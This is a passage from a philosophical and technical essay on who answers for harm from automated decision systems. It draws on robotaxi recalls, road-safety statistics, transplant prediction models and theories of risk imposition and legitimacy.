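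Daniel Tigard, another philosopher, denies that there is a gap to close. As Danaher summarises him, either someone can trace the harm to a responsible human, so there is no gap, or there is no fitting person or machine to blame, so the demand for one is mistaken. This is a good answer to someone who insists that every death must be somebody's fault, but it doesn't tell the cyclist why the taxi moved or settle who should change the planner to prevent another collision.

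Some of this disagreement comes from older disputes about what responsibility is. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, distinguish two views. On the first, others may hold a person responsible only if she already is responsible, typically because she had control and knowledge. On the second, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Strawson, people's practices of resentment, blame and praise make someone responsible. Oimann and Tollon compared seven authors and found that all those who believe in responsibility gaps take the first view. The second view gives society more room to adapt its practices, within limits. If most people began to blame small children as they blame adults, they note, it would be absurd to conclude that the children really were responsible.

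In *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023), the philosopher Trystan Goetze describes how people can answer for harm without being to blame for it. When a child breaks a neighbour's window, people expect the parents to apologise, explain and put things right, even if they couldn't have prevented it. Goetze thinks that the makers and users of a computer system are "entangled" with it in a similar way, and that they should replace it if they can't explain its decisions. On this view, the taxi company owes the cyclist an apology, an explanation and a better planner, even if nobody there was to blame.

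### Danaher's case for leaving some gaps open

Most of these writers assume that a responsibility gap would be bad. Danaher, a legal scholar in Galway, argues that it is sometimes good, because people are better off without the burden of responsibility for certain choices.

He first claims that moral choices are often tragic, meaning that a person can't meet one obligation without failing another. Suppose a doctor can save only one of two patients, one aged 80 and the other 50. Some philosophers say she has no duty to save both, because nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Others say she should save whichever patient would gain more years of healthy life, and that this settles the matter.

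Danaher thinks neither answer removes the sense of having failed someone. He borrows a comparison from the philosopher Bernard Williams. When a man learns that he got married on a Saturday, he stops believing it was a Friday. But if he wants to spend the summer in both Aruba and New York and chooses Aruba, he may go on wishing he had seen New York. Moral conflicts are like conflicts of desire, because we still feel the obligation we didn't meet. Danaher gives two reasons for this, drawn from the philosopher Lisa Tessman: no single scale measures all values, and each person is unique, so saving one doesn't make up for losing another. He accepts that both are controversial, but thinks uncertainty about them is enough to trouble a conscientious person.

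His second claim is that people cope with tragic choices in three ways, each with costs:

- **Illusion.** They persuade themselves that there was no real conflict. This spares them distress and lets them get on with things, but it depends on ignoring the truth and may not last.
- **Delegation.** They let someone else choose, such as a doctor, a judge or an arbitrator. That person may be better placed to decide, but she then carries the distress, and those who always delegate may lose the ability to make moral choices themselves.
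- **Bearing the burden.** They make the choice and accept responsibility for it. This develops moral character, but it can bring crippling guilt, and other people may punish them for a choice that had no right answer.

Danaher's third claim is that delegating a choice to a machine does less harm than delegating it to a person. Facebook's human moderators look at disturbing material so that its users don't have to, and some suffer as a result. As far as anyone can tell, present-day machines don't suffer. But the benefit is lost if people delegate a choice to a machine and then trace all the responsibility back to themselves. To keep it, Danaher says, they must accept that the choice is no longer their duty, and that nobody should therefore blame them for how it turns out.

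He limits the argument to tragic choices, and to systems that are reliable and take account of the relevant moral considerations. He also says people should keep making enough hard choices themselves to stay good at it. Rebecca Crootof reviewed the paper for Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship. She agreed that the exchange might be worthwhile in content moderation, but still expected to keep arguing for closing such gaps.

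### An agonising choice or a standing policy

Danaher defends his view against four criticisms. His answers are fairly persuasive when one person faces one terrible decision, but much less so when a company sets a policy and applies it millions of times.

Critics might say that a lottery would let people escape the burden without a sophisticated machine. Danaher replies that many choices aren't evenly balanced, and that a machine can weigh more information than a person can. This is true of the taxis, because tossing a coin between the lorry and the cyclist would ignore what the company knows about the risks. But it is mainly a reason to let the machine estimate those risks. The company could still decide itself how much a cyclist's injury should count.

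The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci makes a more serious criticism. He argues that people who delegate a choice keep all their responsibility for the result. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget, they must answer for the division as if they had made it themselves. Danaher compares the machine to an arbitrator who settles a dispute between two farmers over a field. The farmers can be right to hand over the dispute, whatever the arbitrator then decides. He adds that people who understand how hard tragic choices are should be slow to blame whoever delegates one, and that perhaps nobody should bear responsibility for the outcome of a tragic choice.

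The comparison with the farmers fails for the taxi company because the company chooses the planner's data and objective and profits from every trip, while the farmers don't train the arbitrator or earn money from each of his decisions. The company also has more time than a doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator, who may have only minutes and whom it would be cruel to blame for either choice. It can spend months measuring how much room its taxis leave, ask cyclists what they think and change the planner if too many people get hurt. Its engineers probably have less anguish to relieve, too, because they never have to look at one person and choose another.

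The third criticism is that companies will use machines to hide their part in a decision, which critics call "agency laundering". Danaher's example is Facebook, which cited the complexity of its algorithms when it denied responsibility for letting advertisers target antisemitic groups. He replies that if a choice is truly tragic, nobody ought to bear responsibility for it, so delegating it to a machine hides no responsibility that anyone should bear. He also wants people to discuss openly, before they delegate a choice, whether it is truly tragic and whether the benefits justify the loss of human agency. A social insurance fund could compensate anyone who suffers unexpected harm.

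Open discussion beforehand is a good safeguard, but it restores much of the responsibility that Danaher hoped to remove. Somebody has to ask whether the choice is tragic, give reasons and defend them later. The company shouldn't do this alone, because it gains by calling a commercial decision a tragedy. The insurance fund would again close only the compensation gap.

Finally, critics say that machines make tragic choices harder to ignore, because designers have to spell out compromises that people usually leave vague. Danaher discusses COMPAS, an algorithm that some American states used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The dispute over its treatment of black defendants showed that no system can satisfy every reasonable definition of fairness at once. Danaher concedes part of the objection, but replies that designers can also build systems that balance several considerations without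 revealing how, and that this opacity is sometimes an advantage in tragic choices.

For a standing policy, that reply gives up an important argument for delegation. Supporters argue that people can inspect and debate a system's trade-offs before anyone gets hurt, but they can't claim this benefit if the designers have deliberately hidden those trade-offs. Opacity also makes it difficult to meet Danaher's own condition that the system take account of the moral considerations at stake. To check that it does, the company would have to test how the planner treats cyclists and lorries, and once it had the results, it would be choosing whether to keep or change that treatment.

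Danaher's argument is more convincing at a hospital bedside. A surgeon with one liver and two patients faces a tragic choice, and if a score decides who gets the liver, she may not feel that she personally condemned the other patient. But other people had time to think about what the score should measure and how much each factor should count. They may not deserve blame when a patient dies waiting, but they can still explain to the family why the liver went to someone else.

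## The objection from predictability

A company may be able to explain a collision afterwards even if it couldn't have foreseen it. Critics of learning systems argue that nobody should hand a safety-critical decision to a machine without knowing what it will do. Supporters often answer that they do know, because they have the crash figures. The two sides may be talking about different kinds of prediction. The taxi company whose cars drifted towards the kerb could forecast that they would hit about 20 cyclists a year, but it couldn't predict which ones.

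At least four things can be hard to predict, and they matter to different people.

| What may be unpredictable | Who most needs to predict it | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The total harm rate | A regulator | Whether to allow the system at all |
| The system's behaviour in a given situation | Other road users | Whether to step off the kerb or pull out |
| The effect of an update | An engineer | Whether to release it |
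| Which individual bears the risk | A patient, or anyone else exposed | Whether to object or ask for a second opinion |

A system can be predictable in one of these ways but not in another. A car that brakes for no reason once every 10,000 miles on average has a steady rate of false alarms, which may satisfy a regulator, but the driver behind can't predict when the next one will happen.

### How many miles it takes

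The obvious way to find out how often a car kills people is to drive it and count. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock worked out how far it would have to go. Their benchmark was the American death rate in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If no deaths occur during the test, the calculation is:

1. Let R be the chance of driving one mile without a death. At the human rate, R = 1 − 0.0000000109.
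2. If every mile is independent of the others, the chance of driving n miles without a death is Rⁿ.
3. A tester who wants 95% confidence needs n to be so large that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record, so Rⁿ = 0.05.
4. That gives n = ln 0.05 / ln R. Because R is so close to 1, ln R is almost exactly minus the death rate, and n is about 2.996 / 0.0000000109, or 275 million miles.

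Human drivers would cause about three deaths over 275 million miles. A hundred test cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Commercial fleets can now cover it faster. In 2025 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimated that Waymo's driverless cars were covering about two million miles a week, which would add up to 275 million miles in a little over two and a half years. But those cars drive on public streets, so the public is exposed to the risk while the evidence is being collected.

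A death during the test makes the test longer, but it doesn't prove that the car is unsafe. By the same reasoning, a tester who sees one death needs about 435 million miles for the same confidence, and one who sees two needs about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock show that stronger claims take much more driving.

| What the tester wants to show with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
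|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur in the test | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting this | 11 billion | 161 million |

Regulators can therefore learn about injuries long before they learn about deaths. That helps, although a car that rarely causes minor injuries could still be bad at avoiding the unusual crashes that kill.

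All these figures depend on the car staying the same throughout the test. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman warns that any software update, equipment change or move into a new area can make past results a worse guide to future ones. A new city has different weather, road layouts and driving habits. The death rate for human drivers there is different too, so the car has to be compared with a new figure.

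Restarting the count after every update would be too strict, since most of the software may be unchanged and engineers will have tested the new version in simulation. A researcher makes this point in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 message to a mailing list on system safety. The researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock's method ignores everything about a car except its accident-free miles, but adds that strong claims remain hard to prove, because confidence after safe driving depends heavily on how confident people were beforehand.

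Suppose engineers are 90% sure that an update makes the car half as deadly as human drivers, but think there is a 10% chance that it makes the car twice as deadly. The fleet then drives 18 million miles in nine weeks without a death. The engineers should lower that 10% only to about 8%, because even a car twice as deadly as human drivers would get that far without a death about two times in three. Their confidence still comes almost entirely from the work they did before the release.

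### Equally accurate models, different patients

Even if a regulator knew the harm rate exactly, it wouldn't know who would be harmed. With a learning system, who is harmed can depend partly on chance. Engineers usually give a neural network random starting weights and show it the training cases in random order, and the cases are only a sample of past patients. If they train the same network twice, they can get two models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about some people.

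For example, a hospital might have two models that predict which of 1,000 patients will die within 90 days without a transplant. Each predicts correctly for 900 patients, and both are wrong about the same 60. Each is also wrong about 40 patients whom the other gets right, so the models disagree about 80 patients. Because they are equally accurate, accuracy gives the hospital no reason to prefer either one. If it installs the model that finished training last, how urgent those 80 patients appear to be will depend on which model happened to finish last.

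*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this kind of chance with the law's concern about arbitrary decisions and due process. Its measure, self-consistency, is roughly how often models trained in the same way agree about the same person. In a simple version, if a share p of the models classify a patient as high-risk, two models picked at random agree about her with probability p² + (1 − p)². When 95% of the models give the same answer, two of them agree about 90% of the time. When the models split evenly, two of them agree only half the time, and her classification is no better than a coin toss.

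Sunstein is right that a single model removes the variation between surgeons, but training can bring some variation back. Patients cannot see this variation, whereas in a lottery they would at least know that chance played a role. Bad luck can also last longer with a model. A patient whom one surgeon underrates may later see a different surgeon, but a model that underrates her will keep doing so until her record changes or somebody retrains it.

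As one remedy, Cooper examines combining many models and having the system abstain when they disagree too much. The hospital would then know which predictions were fragile, but someone would still have to decide about those patients.

### Listing hazards in advance

A cyclist needs to know what the car beside her is about to do, and she can't predict that from a death rate. An older safety method in the car industry deals with behaviour more directly. As Koopman and Widen describe it, engineers list the hazards, such as brakes that fail at speed. They rate each one by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could still prevent harm. They then add safeguards until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk. Manufacturers presume that a car that passes is safe, and any safety defect that appears later counts as a failure of development or manufacturing.

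The method suits brakes, because engineers know what brakes should do and the main ways they fail. It is harder to apply to learned behaviour, because ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions, and a learning system can hurt someone when every part is working as designed. A companion standard, ISO 21448, is meant to cover such cases. It has engineers search for situations that expose a technical limit or a gap in the specification until the remaining risk is reasonable. But this approach still depends on their being able to write a complete enough specification before the car goes on sale.

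Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following a long articulated bus. Its software detected both halves of the bus but tracked only the front one, and the car drove into the back. An engineer would surely have listed "fails to detect a bus" as a hazard, but probably not "detects both halves of a bus and ignores one". She could at least go through the rules of a hand-written program and ask what each might do wrong, but a trained network has no such list of rules.

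The older method also relies on having a driver. Without one, nobody in the car can take control when something goes wrong, and nobody can look at the weather and decide not to set out. The car has to detect when it is outside the conditions it was designed for, and then quickly do something safe.

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) draws on Nancy Leveson's work on system safety to criticise how engineers train these systems. Training makes bad outputs less likely but does not rule out harm, and it combines many dangerous situations into one score without specifying any of them. Leveson defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to an accident if the conditions around it are at their worst. The aim is then to keep the system out of that state altogether, which may require a constraint on the software, better instructions for staff or a rule about where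 the system can operate.

One robotaxi accident shows why this helps. Another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a robotaxi, which braked hard but still hit them. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of the pedestrian and then pulled over, dragging the person underneath. According to Koopman and Widen, the company tried to present this as a freak event nobody could have foreseen. But nobody had to foresee that exact sequence to write a rule that a car that has just hit someone must stay still until it is clear where that person is.

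But such constraints can conflict. A car that stops in every uncertain situation may avoid a crash, but it may also block a fire engine. Engineers still have to think about what is happening around the car, and they will sometimes miss something.

### Faults that a whole fleet shared

In Texas, drivers who approach a school bus with its stop signals on must stop and stay stopped. Waymo's software already had a feature to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025 the company released an update that changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on while the stop signals were still on. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), 3,067 vehicles had the fault. Waymo traced the first known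 case to 22 September, and its cars had collected 12 related traffic citations by mid-November. None of the cars hit anyone.

The fault is worrying to an engineer because it came from combining an existing feature for priority vehicles with a new prediction method. The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the prediction method had nothing specifically to do with school buses.

Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November, but its cars continued to pass school buses. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US accident investigator, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped correctly and prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether it was facing a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car, which was designed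 to give the assistant the final word, drove past the bus.

In November 2026 the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said that every car had the fix (Reuters, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

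A second shared fault involved motorway roadworks. In June 2026 Waymo recalled almost 4,000 cars because their software could fail to recognise closed ramps and construction zones, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). A car could enter a closed zone and, in NHTSA's words, "continue driving at speed". Waymo restricted motorway driving while it worked on a fix.

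The problem came back on 5 November, when three Waymo cars entered the same construction closure on Route 101 in California, as the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) describes. An investigator might have blamed the signs if three human drivers had done this, but the same software was driving all three cars, so it is an equally obvious possible cause. Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026) reports that California barred Waymo from its freeways from 11 November, and that the company then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it offered them.

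Waymo has since issued another recall, covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. At the end of November Waymo was still working on a fix and keeping its cars off freeways.

An outside event can also stop many cars at once, even if their software hasn't changed. Koopman and Widen describe a group of robotaxis that got stranded after crowds at a concert on another street overloaded the mobile phone network. Koopman also lists blocked junctions during a power cut among the risks robotaxis can impose on everybody else.

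### Fix it once, or fail all at once

Supporters can fairly reply that human drivers are harder to predict than any of these cars. A single driving test reveals little about how a person will drive when tired or late for work, while simulated tests of a fixed version of the software apply to every car that runs it. In the Austin case, five other vehicles also passed the bus, and their drivers can't be corrected with a software update.

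A company can sometimes correct a whole fleet of automated cars faster than any road safety campaign could correct thousands of human drivers. In one collision, a Waymo car followed a police officer's directions at a junction, but something then blocked its view of the officer. Waymo changed how its cars respond to such directions and had updated the fleet by 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

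But sending a fix to every car helps only if the fix works, and the school bus and closed lane cases show that a first attempt can fail. An update can also introduce a new fault in every car.

Shared faults cause a further problem because they can stop many cars at once. Suppose a fleet has 3,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blocking a junction on any given day. If the cars fail independently, about three block a junction each day, and more than ten do so on only about one day in nine years. Now suppose the cars never fail separately, but a power cut stops all 3,000 about once in 1,000 days. The average is still three a day, but nearly three years pass without any trouble and then 3,000 cars stop on one evening, just when ambulances may be most in demand. Tow trucks and police officers can deal with three stopped cars a day but not with 3,000 at once.

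Shared faults also weaken the evidence from mileage. The formula for 275 million miles treats every mile as an independent test, but if 3,000 cars drive through the same week without a power cut, none of their miles test how the fleet handles one. At two million miles a week, this imaginary fleet would have a 38% chance of completing the 275 million miles without encountering a power cut. For this kind of fault, a regulator should care less about how many miles the cars drove than about the range of conditions they drove in.

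A fault that every car shares can also put the same group of people in danger repeatedly. Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots". In the Waymo cases, these groups were schoolchildren and road workers. A fleet could have fewer serious crashes overall, as Waymo says its own does, and still transfer risk to both groups.

Companies can reduce the danger by releasing updates gradually, so that they can catch a bad one before it reaches every car. Waymo already does this, but its August 2025 update was in most of the fleet by mid-September, about a week before the first school-bus case the company knows of. Gradual release is best at catching faults that appear often. For rarer ones, it is safer to keep the cars away from situations they handle badly until engineers have shown that a fix works. According to NHTSA, Waymo did this in April 2026, when it tightened its weather limits because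 its cars could drive into standing water on faster roads. Such limits have a drawback, since a passenger who can't get a robotaxi in heavy rain may drive herself instead, but they protect people without requiring anyone to predict exactly what the car would have done.

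## The objection from legitimacy

Even if the taxi company could explain every collision and had correctly predicted their number, the cyclist with the broken hip could still ask who gave it the right to move its cars towards her to keep them away from lorries. Legitimacy is the right of a decision-maker to impose a decision on the people it affects, and a good decision doesn't automatically confer that right. A neighbour who is better at investing than you are may not invest your savings without asking. Critics of delegation think that a company, likewise, may not redistribute danger without asking, even if its system distributes it better than human drivers do.

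Whether they are right depends partly on when anyone may put other people at risk, with or without a machine.

### When one person may endanger another

Almost everything people do puts somebody else at slight risk. If everyone had an absolute right not to be exposed to risk, any resident could forbid all the cars in town. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the philosophical literature in 2012, call this the "problem of paralysis". Consent doesn't solve it, because a driver can't ask everyone she passes. Compensation doesn't fully solve it either. BMJ's *Covid-19 and the ethics of risk* (2020) points out that nobody can compensate a dead person, and that people who are never harmed may still live in fear and receive no compensation for it.

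The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson doubts that people have a right only against risks above a certain size. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he cites Robert Nozick's argument that a theory on which stealing a penny violates someone's rights sets no minimum size for a harm, so it has no obvious basis for setting a minimum probability.

Risk analysts usually accept a risk if its total benefits outweigh the total expected harm. Hansson tests this with the example of a gas leak in a chemical factory. If the managers send in the only repairman, he has a 90% chance of dying. If they release the gas outside, he is safe, but 10,000 neighbours each have a 0.1% chance of dying. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second, so by the usual method the managers should send him in. Hansson thinks a rational manager could refuse to do so, because it would be unfair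 to the repairman.

*Seven Myths of Risk* (Hansson, 2000) objects more generally that this method lets a large enough gain for some people justify any danger to others. It notes that mainstream economists won't say one person's gain outweighs another's loss unless the loser consents, but risk analysts routinely do.

Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by other people, which strong enough reasons can override. He considers five possible rules for deciding when reasons are strong enough. The rules give different answers about the invented city, where automated cars cut yearly deaths among car occupants from 10 to 4 but raised deaths among cyclists from 10 to 12. The table applies each rule to a cyclist who never travels by car.

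| Others may expose her to a risk only if | Is her extra risk acceptable? |
|---|---|
| A greater benefit to anyone outweighs it | Yes, because four fewer people die |
| A greater benefit to her outweighs it | No, because safer cars don't help her |
| It benefits her more, or people share the same risk in an arrangement that benefits her overall | No, because she gets nothing in return |
| It belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage | Perhaps, if she gains enough from things like deliveries by road |
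| It belongs to such a system and the system is also equitable | Only if she gets a fair share of the gains |

Hansson prefers the last rule because, without its fairness requirement, a society could give all its dangerous jobs to one class, as long as that class was slightly better off than it would be outside society. He calls the rule preliminary, and it leaves open how much of social life to count as part of the "system". The more a city includes, the easier it is to find some benefit that makes up for the cyclist's extra danger.

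Hansson's rule changes what the city has to prove. The city must give the cyclist a reason to accept her own risk, and the fall in total deaths from 20 to 16 isn't one. Suppose the city could make the cars leave cyclists more room, which would bring cyclists' deaths back down to 10 but raise deaths among car occupants from 4 to 7. That policy is much easier to defend under Hansson's rule because, although 17 people would die each year instead of 16, nobody would be in more danger than before the cars arrived.

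*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests starting by asking who is exposed to the risk, who benefits from it and who decides. A human driver has all three roles, since she chooses how to drive, gets where she is going and may be hurt in a crash. With a driverless taxi, the company decides and profits, the passenger benefits and runs some risk, and a nearby cyclist is only exposed.

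### A good bet for each person

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory of contractualism gives a more exact test. An action is right only if the person taking it can justify it to each individual affected. Applying the test means comparing the strongest complaint any one person would have under each option, without adding different people's complaints together. A doctor should therefore save one patient from death rather than spare any number of people a headache.

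It is harder to apply when nobody knows who will be harmed. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) proposes judging a policy ex ante, by each person's chances before the event. On this view, a policy that was the best available bet for each person is justified to everyone, including those who are later harmed. The ex post view judges a policy by the harm people are expected to suffer in the end.

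*On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger, 2018) explains the difference with one of Frick's examples. A virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. If full health is worth 10, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, the risky vaccine is worth 9.99 to each child and the safe one 8. Frick would choose the risky vaccine because it is better for every child beforehand. The ex post view favours the safe one because about 1,000 children would die with the risky one, and each would have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg.

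The invented city differs from this example because cyclists who never use cars can only lose. Their yearly risk of death rises by 20 in a million, while each car occupant's falls by 6 in a million. The cyclist has the stronger complaint, judged ex ante and on safety alone, so the city should reject the policy even though it saves four lives. The version that leaves cyclists more room is acceptable on the same basis, because it lowers car occupants' risk by 3 in a million without raising cyclists' risk.

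But ex ante contractualists also count benefits other than safety. At the official American values of $9.4 million for a prevented death and $13.30 for an hour of travel time, the cyclist's extra risk is valued at $188 a year and the occupant's safety gain at about $56. If automated driving also freed about ten hours a year for each occupant, the occupant's claim would be about as strong as the cyclist's. Ex ante contractualism, which seemed to protect cyclists, could then allow two more cyclist deaths a year in order to give occupants time for activities such as reading.

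The ex post view has a different problem in the city case. It gives no reason to prefer 16 deaths to 20 without some further rule for counting deaths, because people will die on the roads under either policy and the strongest complaint against each is a lost life.

Rüger objects that Frick's view makes too much depend on whether anyone knows who the victim will be. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, one of them weaker than the rest. A bystander must choose between one shot that will kill the hostage in the weak box and 25 shots that will permanently disfigure the others, reducing their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If the bystander can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualism requires her to save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. Each hostage's expected well-being is then about 9.62 with the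 single shot and 9.52 with the 25 shots, so Frick's view favours killing somebody. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should make a difference.

This matters for car fleets because nobody knows beforehand which people they will hit. A company that never checked whom its cars endangered could say that, as far as it knew, everyone could expect to benefit from them overall. Frick partly answers this, because he excuses ignorance only when finding out would be a greater burden than people can reasonably expect. The taxi company could easily have tested its planner with simulated cyclists.

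Compensation raises another difficulty for ex ante contractualism. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies and loses an arm when debris falls from an airliner. Each of the ten million people who live under flight paths but don't fly had a one-in-a-million chance of this injury. Suppose $500,000 would make up for it. An airline could promise that sum to anyone hit, or give everyone at risk 50 cents and pay the victims nothing more. Before the accident, both offers have the same expected value, so ex ante contractualism can't explain why Jeb should get the $500,000. Endörfer calls this callous. On the ex post view, full compensation would weaken Jeb's complaint enough to make flying permissible. This also answers the common criticism that the ex post view would ban almost everything.

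The taxi company could likewise pay for the cyclist's treatment and lost wages. But it couldn't compensate a cyclist who died, so for fatal crashes the ex post view remains very restrictive.

Fried (2011) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?* that contractualists can't avoid adding up benefits and harms across people. She argues that ordinary activities all carry some risk, and that society can regulate them only by letting small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. The choice between 16 and 17 deaths partly supports her, because a city that chooses 17 to protect cyclists should still be able to say how many extra deaths it would accept before changing its mind.

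### Why lower net risk is not enough

Koopman and Widen argue that a fall in total deaths doesn't excuse a transfer of risk to vulnerable people. They imagine cars that halve road deaths, except that every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They also draw on the law, which doesn't let people offset a wrong against past good deeds. Someone who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". They want automated cars to meet six conditions at once:

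- The cars cause no more harm than human drivers would in similar vehicles and conditions.
- They transfer as little risk as possible, and none on balance to vulnerable or disadvantaged groups.
- They almost never drive in a way that would count as negligent in a person, and they drive defensively around other people's mistakes.
- Their makers follow the industry's own safety standards.
- No particular behaviour of the cars poses an unreasonable risk, whatever the overall figures show.
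- Their makers deal with ethical concerns such as openness about crashes, and don't use test drivers or customers to take the blame.

In an interview with Autonomous Vehicle International, Koopman said that companies should satisfy all such constraints before optimising for safety or profit. If everything goes into one cost function instead, a large enough benefit to car occupants can always outweigh a harm to cyclists. Under a constraint that cyclists' risk must not rise, the city has to choose the policy with 17 deaths over the one with 16.

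Koopman and Widen also see a transfer of risk when a company sells immature cars so that they can improve with experience, because this endangers today's road users to protect future ones. RAND's argument for early sales avoids the worst version of this problem because it requires the cars to be slightly safer than human drivers from the start. But even cars that are safer on average may put particular groups at more risk while they improve.

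They suggest that, in an unavoidable crash, a car that is likely to hit someone may try to reduce the harm but may not steer into anyone who was not already in danger. It could not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this may not save the most lives, but think it defensible until people agree on something better.

Much of Koopman and Widen's case is a prediction that the public won't accept risk transfers, which doesn't show that the transfers are wrong. A ban on transfers also needs limits. If a regulator divides road users finely enough, by age, district and time of day, almost any change will put some small group at greater risk. Their focus on vulnerable and disadvantaged groups makes the rule workable, but somebody then has to decide which groups qualify.

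### Legitimacy is separate from fairness

Leaving cyclists more room would make the city's policy fairer, but it wouldn't show that the company had any right to set it. In *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish fairness, which concerns how a system treats different groups, from legitimacy, which concerns whether anyone should use such a system in that setting at all. They think the question of legitimacy should come first. For example, making facial analysis equally accurate for every racial group doesn't answer people who object to its use for oppression. Companies often find it easier to equalise a system's figures across groups than to justify using it.

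The chapter distinguishes three kinds of automation, which raise different problems. In the simplest kind, programmers turn existing written rules into software, so the software can't account for facts the rules don't cover. For example, an assessor for one American care programme recorded an amputee as having no foot problems.

Another kind of system learns to imitate past human decisions. The taxi planner does this, which risks making drivers' old habits look like an objective standard.

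Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan worry most about "predictive optimization", in which a computer finds whatever pattern best predicts a chosen outcome and an organisation bases its decisions on the prediction. People who write a policy by hand can argue about how much each factor should count, but with a learned rule they mostly argue about which outcome to predict, because the computer derives the weights from the data. For example, a hospital that ranks patients by their predicted chance of dying within 90 days without a transplant leaves out how long each would live with one, unless it includes that in the outcome too.

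The choice of which outcome to predict can do serious harm. One American health system picked patients for extra care using an algorithm trained to predict costs. Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, partly because they received less care, so the algorithm underestimated how much Black patients would benefit. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan add that cutting costs may have been the organisation's real aim. In that case, a better measure of illness wouldn't have answered the objection.

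Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan develop this criticism in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023). They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and examined eight uses in detail, including the prediction of reoffending. They argue that good predictions don't always lead to good decisions, that developers often can't measure what matters, and that the people a system judges may differ from those in its training data. They also argue that letting people contest decisions uses up much of the money automation was meant to save. They found that their criticisms applied to all eight uses and were hard to fix by changing a system's design. They conclude that developers should have to show that such a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

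The criticism applies more to hospitals than to cars. A car mostly predicts where a pedestrian will be in the next few seconds, and the prediction can be checked almost immediately. A transplant score predicts what will happen to a person over months or years, and if she doesn't get the liver, nobody learns how she would have done with it. Even there, the textbook does not reject prediction in general, but asks decision-makers to show that the outcome serves goals everyone affected can accept, that the system is accurate and that people have some way to challenge it.

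### Drivers and doctors have no mandate either

Supporters of delegation can reply that nobody voted for human drivers' habits either. A driver decides how much room to leave a cyclist without asking her, and a surgeon who picks one patient for a liver doesn't ask the others on the list. If the lack of a mandate makes automated decisions illegitimate, it seems to make these human decisions illegitimate too.

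Hansson's work suggests one difference between drivers and a company that owns 3,000 taxis. Drivers expose one another to danger under the same rules, and each accepts some risk in return for being allowed to drive. The company exposes others to danger but cannot be physically injured itself. This is only a partial answer, because a cyclist who never drives also gets little from the drivers' arrangement.

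Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan have a stronger reply. They argue that critics should compare a learning system with an institution, not with one person. Organisations use written rules, stated reasons and appeals because individual judgement is unreliable. A hospital that replaces its allocation rules with a score therefore can't excuse the score by saying that surgeons' reasoning is hard to understand too. Automation can also concentrate power. If one company's software drives all the cars, a single decision at that company affects every trip a cyclist makes, whereas human drivers each use their own judgement.

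Even so, supporters are right that the present arrangement has no special claim to legitimacy. Before the automated cars arrived, the city's cyclists faced ten times the risk that car occupants did, and nobody had asked them to agree to it. A rule that only forbids making cyclists worse off uses that risk as its baseline without justifying it.

Manufacturers can build in principles for sharing out risk before any crash happens. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen argues that people who choose to ride in a self-driving vehicle take on some responsibility for the danger it creates, so, other things being equal, the vehicle should shift risk from bystanders to its users. This would reverse the taxi's drift towards the kerb, though a company might find such cars harder to sell.

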